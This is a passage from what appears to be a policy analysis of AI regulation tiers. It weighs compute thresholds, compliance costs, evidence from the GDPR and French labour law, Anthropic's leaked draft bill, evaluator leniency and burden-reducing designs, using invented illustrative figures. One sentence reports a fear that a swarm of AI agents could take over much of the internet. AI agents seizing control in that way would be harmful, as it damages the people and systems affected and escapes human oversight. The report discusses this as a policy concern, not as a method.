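The average number of models covered per catch would mislead a legislator here, because most of the catches come from the first ten models. The lower threshold covers 40 models for 9 catches, or about 4.4 models per catch, but each of the last two catches requires covering another 15. The table extends the invented case to a third threshold and assumes that the duties cost $2 million per model.

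| Threshold | Models covered | Dangerous models caught | Extra models per extra catch | Harm each extra catch must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 7 | 1.4 | $2.9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 40 | 9 | 15 | $30 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 200 | 10 | 160 | $320 million |

Catching a dangerous model prevents only part of the expected harm, because the duties may not work. If the model could cause a $100 billion disaster and the duties halve the chance of it, the 10^25 threshold is worth its cost when the chance without the duties exceeds 6 in 10,000 ($30 million / (0.5 × $100 billion)). For a $10 trillion disaster, that figure falls to 6 in a million.

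Catastrophic harm favours the lower threshold, but the decision then depends on a probability that nobody can measure. An expert who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 will disagree about the $100 billion case. However large the disaster, the 10^24 threshold would not be worth its cost if it caught no dangerous models that the 10^25 threshold misses.

Delay, by contrast, raises the break-even harm. If each covered model has to wait a month for approval and loses $20 million in revenue, the cost per covered model, c, rises from $2 million to $22 million and the break-even harm from $30 million to $330 million. Customers also lose during the wait, but only the added value of the new model over the one they already have.

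According to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, export controls made Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models unavailable for 18 days in 2026. At an assumed $10 million a day, that delay would have cost $180 million, or 90 times the $2 million in the example. Export controls differ from risk tiers, but the comparison suggests that having to wait for permission could cost developers more than having to file a report.

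### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates are for companies that build or use high-risk AI systems. Many of these companies are downstream developers. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, and a business using the system might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. For these figures, the Commission drew on a study it had paid for, in which consultants listed the tasks each requirement involved and priced the working time.

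Later that year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from large technology companies, used the same study to estimate much higher costs. It put the Act's cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years, and said a small firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. Much of the difference for a single firm comes from the quality management system, a set of internal procedures and records that the consultants expected to cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch. A medical device maker already has one, but a start-up may not. The study's estimate is therefore too low for many newcomers, and the Center's is too high for most established firms. Both estimates were made before the rules applied.

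The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the July 2026 amendment, estimated that its changes would save businesses and public administrations a total of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The Commission relied mainly on its own analysis and had a reason to present its reforms as valuable. The estimate is also of little use for judging the cost of the systemic-risk tier because, as Constantin points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026), the final amendment left that tier's duties unchanged.

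There is much less evidence on compliance costs for frontier developers, so this estimate uses an invented budget. A developer might employ 20 people on compliance at $400,000 each and pay outside evaluators $2 million, for a total of $10 million a year. If it releases five models a year, that is $2 million per model. The total would be 2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but 0.1% for one that brings in $10 billion. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower. The added cost also depends heavily on whether the company would have done the same testing anyway.

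### Evidence from other regulation

Researchers have had longer to measure the effects of older rules. What they found applies to AI tiers only by analogy.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared young technology companies in the EU with American ones before and after that date. Relative to the United States, investors made fewer deals in the EU and put less money into each. An early version estimated that weekly deals fell by 17.6%. The study covers only the short run, when investors were still unsure how officials would apply the law.

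*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It attributes the exit of about a third of them to the GDPR and finds that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Its model of the market implies that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps. The paper does not put a value on the privacy that people gained.

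These are large effects, but the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, including a single programmer who offers a free game. A tier that covers a dozen companies could not drive out a third of the market. The comparison is more relevant to proposals that would put duties on thousands of downstream firms.

French labour law is a closer comparison for the effects of a threshold. Many of its duties begin at 50 employees, and unusually many firms have 49 or slightly fewer. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates that the rules act like a 2.3% tax on labour and cost France 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) finds from patent data that firms just below the threshold innovate less, apparently because growth would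 bring them under the rules, and that this lowers total innovation by about 5%.

An AI company could face the same incentive. Suppose the upper tier starts at $500 million in revenue, the duties cost $10 million a year and the company keeps 20% of each extra dollar as profit. It would need about $550 million in revenue to earn as much profit as it did just below the threshold. A company growing 10% a year would take a full year to get from $500 million to $550 million, and might well decide to stay below the threshold. A company that triples its revenue every year would take about a month. Successful AI start-ups are more like the second company, so the French result probably overstates the problem for them. It applies better to compute thresholds, because a developer can plan a training run to end at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

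### Incumbents, newcomers and open models

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing "regulatory capture", or government rules that suit the company. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state rules that damage start-ups. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes the theory behind the accusation, which is that strict rules only Anthropic can easily follow would remove competition from start-ups and open-source models.

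The GDPR offers some support for the capture theory. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% just after the law took effect, and that the suppliers' market became 17% more concentrated. A fixed cost is harder on a small firm, but a rule that exempts small developers puts the whole cost on the incumbents. Large developers also disagree about which rules they want. A Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months set Anthropic against other large companies (The Information, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*). The capture theory is therefore plausible for broad rules but weak for rules limited to the largest firms, although a start-up that succeeds will eventually have to meet duties that its older rivals helped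 to write.

Companies also warn that research will move abroad. Moving a laboratory does little to avoid the EU or New York rules, which depend on where a company offers its model. A company can avoid them by withholding the model, but users there then lose access to it. Meta did this in 2024 when it kept versions of Llama that can interpret images out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A rule on research itself, such as the limits in California's SB 27, gives a laboratory more reason to move, because such a rule depends on where the work happens.

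Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint. Downloaded copies of their models are hard to monitor, and a rule that gives credit for safeguards will treat their models more severely than closed ones. This stricter treatment reflects a real difference in risk for the most capable models, but for less capable ones it mostly burdens university groups and small companies whose models outside researchers use to study AI. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would therefore burden open-weight developers more per model than closed developers, unless the duties account for how a model is released.

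Supporters of regulation reply that clear rules can help an industry. *California's Proposed Regulation Would Strengthen, Not Harm, AI* (Saxenian) argues this about a state bill on the most powerful models. Lorica is cautious about new regulation, but suggests a practical way it could help the industry in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026). Credible independent assessments could help technology managers compare models and insurers price the risk. A hospital that can't test a chatbot itself might buy one that a trusted laboratory has tested. This seems right for assessments that buyers can read, but a confidential report to a regulator would not help the hospital choose. Nobody has yet measured how much extra demand such assessments create.

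### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

These arguments came up together in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Reuters reported the news on 16 October in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as a translation of the company's Advanced AI Framework into legislative language.

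Anthropic (2026) published that framework in June. A developer would have to meet both of these conditions to be covered:

- it develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP of training;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A covered developer would publish a safety framework, a report on each model that is significantly more capable or less protected, and a general risk report every six months. It would also have to hire an independent evaluator, test its own security and report critical incidents within 15 days. A government agency would review the definition of a covered developer at least once a year.

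Sacks objected to the compute threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he agreed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The warning is fair if compute alone determines coverage, because many start-ups can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP and the number of models above that level is growing quickly.

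The second condition in Anthropic's framework, a revenue and spending test, is the best answer to Sacks's objection. A start-up that spends $50 million on training and earns $100 million would have no duties. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the combined test as reaching a small number of developers. The framework is also more lenient towards small firms than Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, which gave about $100 million in revenue as an example of a cut-off. Sacks's objection is therefore strong only if the bill omits the revenue and spending test or lets officials remove it later. However, Anthropic suggests adding a threshold based on capability if dangerous models become cheaper to train, which could extend duties to smaller firms.

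Cimino's statement mostly answered critics from the other side, who thought the draft was too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to go to federal court to block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and meet the same threshold for casualties or damage as in California's law. The bill would also override some state AI laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

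In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) finds the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, users and the public (c in the break-even example). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode observed that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available (h).

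Cimino defended a meaningful burden of proof because the power to stop a model could be abused, but agreed that the burden must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough". Mowshowitz thinks that the central problem remains and that Anthropic has put its business interests first. Sacks is worried about how many companies the bill covers, while Hashim and Calvin are worried about how little the government could do about a dangerous model once it found one. Congress could address much of both complaints by covering few companies and giving officials stronger powers over them.

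### The costs of monitoring

Monitoring creates security risks that do not appear in a developer's compliance budget. Every outside body with access to a company's secrets could leak them. If five evaluators and agencies each have a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^5, or almost 10%. Anthropic would forbid evaluators to copy or keep confidential information and require them to protect any version of a model with fewer restrictions as carefully as its danger warrants. Publishing details of incidents can also help attackers, as Lorica notes.

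Screening more users reduces privacy. At the error rates in the earlier screening example, staff will read the conversations of about 1,000 more innocent people for every additional 100 million users screened, even if none of those users is an attacker. Extending the duty from a few large chatbots to every downstream product would expose many more innocent people to this review, and the smaller companies reading their conversations may be less able to protect them.

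A wider tier also spreads a regulator's staff more thinly. The AI Office's 36-person enforcement unit would have 3.6 people per model if the threshold covered 10 models, and 0.9 if it covered 40. If officials then missed one of the seven dangerous models they would have caught under the higher threshold, the lower threshold would catch only one more dangerous model overall instead of two, and the break-even harm would double to 30c. Money alone may not prevent this, because Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand the systems. The European Commission estimated that the new tasks in its 2025 proposal would take 53 full-time staff, of whom it could transfer 15 from other work.

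Private evaluators could fill some of the gap, but a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator may pick a lenient one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI made this criticism of the draft bill, predicting that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Lorica compares the problem to the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic's framework suggests rating the evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random. That would weaken evaluators' incentive to be lenient, which is a good reason to prefer the framework to the leaked draft on this point.

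### When delay is the aim

Some advocates of regulation do not see delay as a cost. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow how quickly models become more capable, so that developers have time to make them safe and outside evaluators can confirm that they are safe. Constantin reports that Amodei fears a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for some way to pace development.

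Someone with this view would count the month's delay in the earlier example as a benefit to society as well as a loss of $20 million in revenue. If society gains $25 million from each month's delay, c falls from $22 million to minus $3 million, and the lower threshold is worthwhile even if it catches nothing. Better data on compliance costs won't resolve a disagreement about whether c is positive. But the case for pacing applies to the leading models, whose abilities are new. Delaying a harmless model that is two years behind the best does almost nothing to slow the frontier, so even supporters of a slowdown have little reason to delay most of the 30 extra models.

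### Designs that reduce the burden

Legislators have several ways to lower the cost of wider coverage. The table applies them to lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which covers 30 more models at a cost of $2 million each. All the figures are invented.

| Design | Assumption | Extra cost | Extra catches | Cost per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 30 models have full duties | $60 million | 2 | $30 million |
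| Exemption for small firms | 18 models are exempt, one of them dangerous | $24 million | 1 | $24 million |
| Sandbox | Halves the cost for five models | $55 million | 2 | $27.5 million |
| Rebuttal | 20 harmless models leave the tier halfway through | $40 million | 2 | $20 million |
| Phased duties | A $100,000 test for all; full duties for the two dangerous models and three false alarms | $13 million | 2 | $6.5 million |
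| One report for several regulators | Cuts each model's cost by 15% | $51 million | 2 | $25.5 million |

Exempting small firms avoids the most certain cost of regulation, but it also leaves out any dangerous model that a small firm builds. The EU instead lightens small firms' duties, for example by simplifying documentation. The European Commission has proposed extending this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. The extension would reduce the kind of penalty for growth seen at the French threshold, but it would create a new one at the top of the small mid-cap range.

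In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision and gets advice on how to comply. The European Commission has proposed an EU-level sandbox, which the AI Office would run from 2028. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) found in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* that young firms in British finance raised about 15% more capital after entering one. The comparison with AI is closest for a start-up with a medical or hiring product. It is weaker for a very capable model, because a sandbox would not stop someone from stealing the weights.

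How soon rebuttal helps a developer depends on how quickly the regulator decides, and under EU law the duties continue in the meantime. A deadline for the decision, say three months, would make the existing right to rebut more useful. Arranging for several jurisdictions to accept the same report is easier. SB 53 already allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, if one exists. Regulators in Brussels, California and New York could agree on a common form even while their deadlines and definitions differ, and the developer could send it to all of them by the earliest deadline.

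Phased duties, which follow the compute-first, tests-second approach described earlier, save by far the most in the example because 25 of the 30 extra models need only a cheap test. The result depends on the test's accuracy. If the test missed one of the two dangerous models, phased duties would cost an extra $11 million and catch only the other. That is still much less per catch than full duties for everyone, but it would leave a dangerous model in the lower tier.
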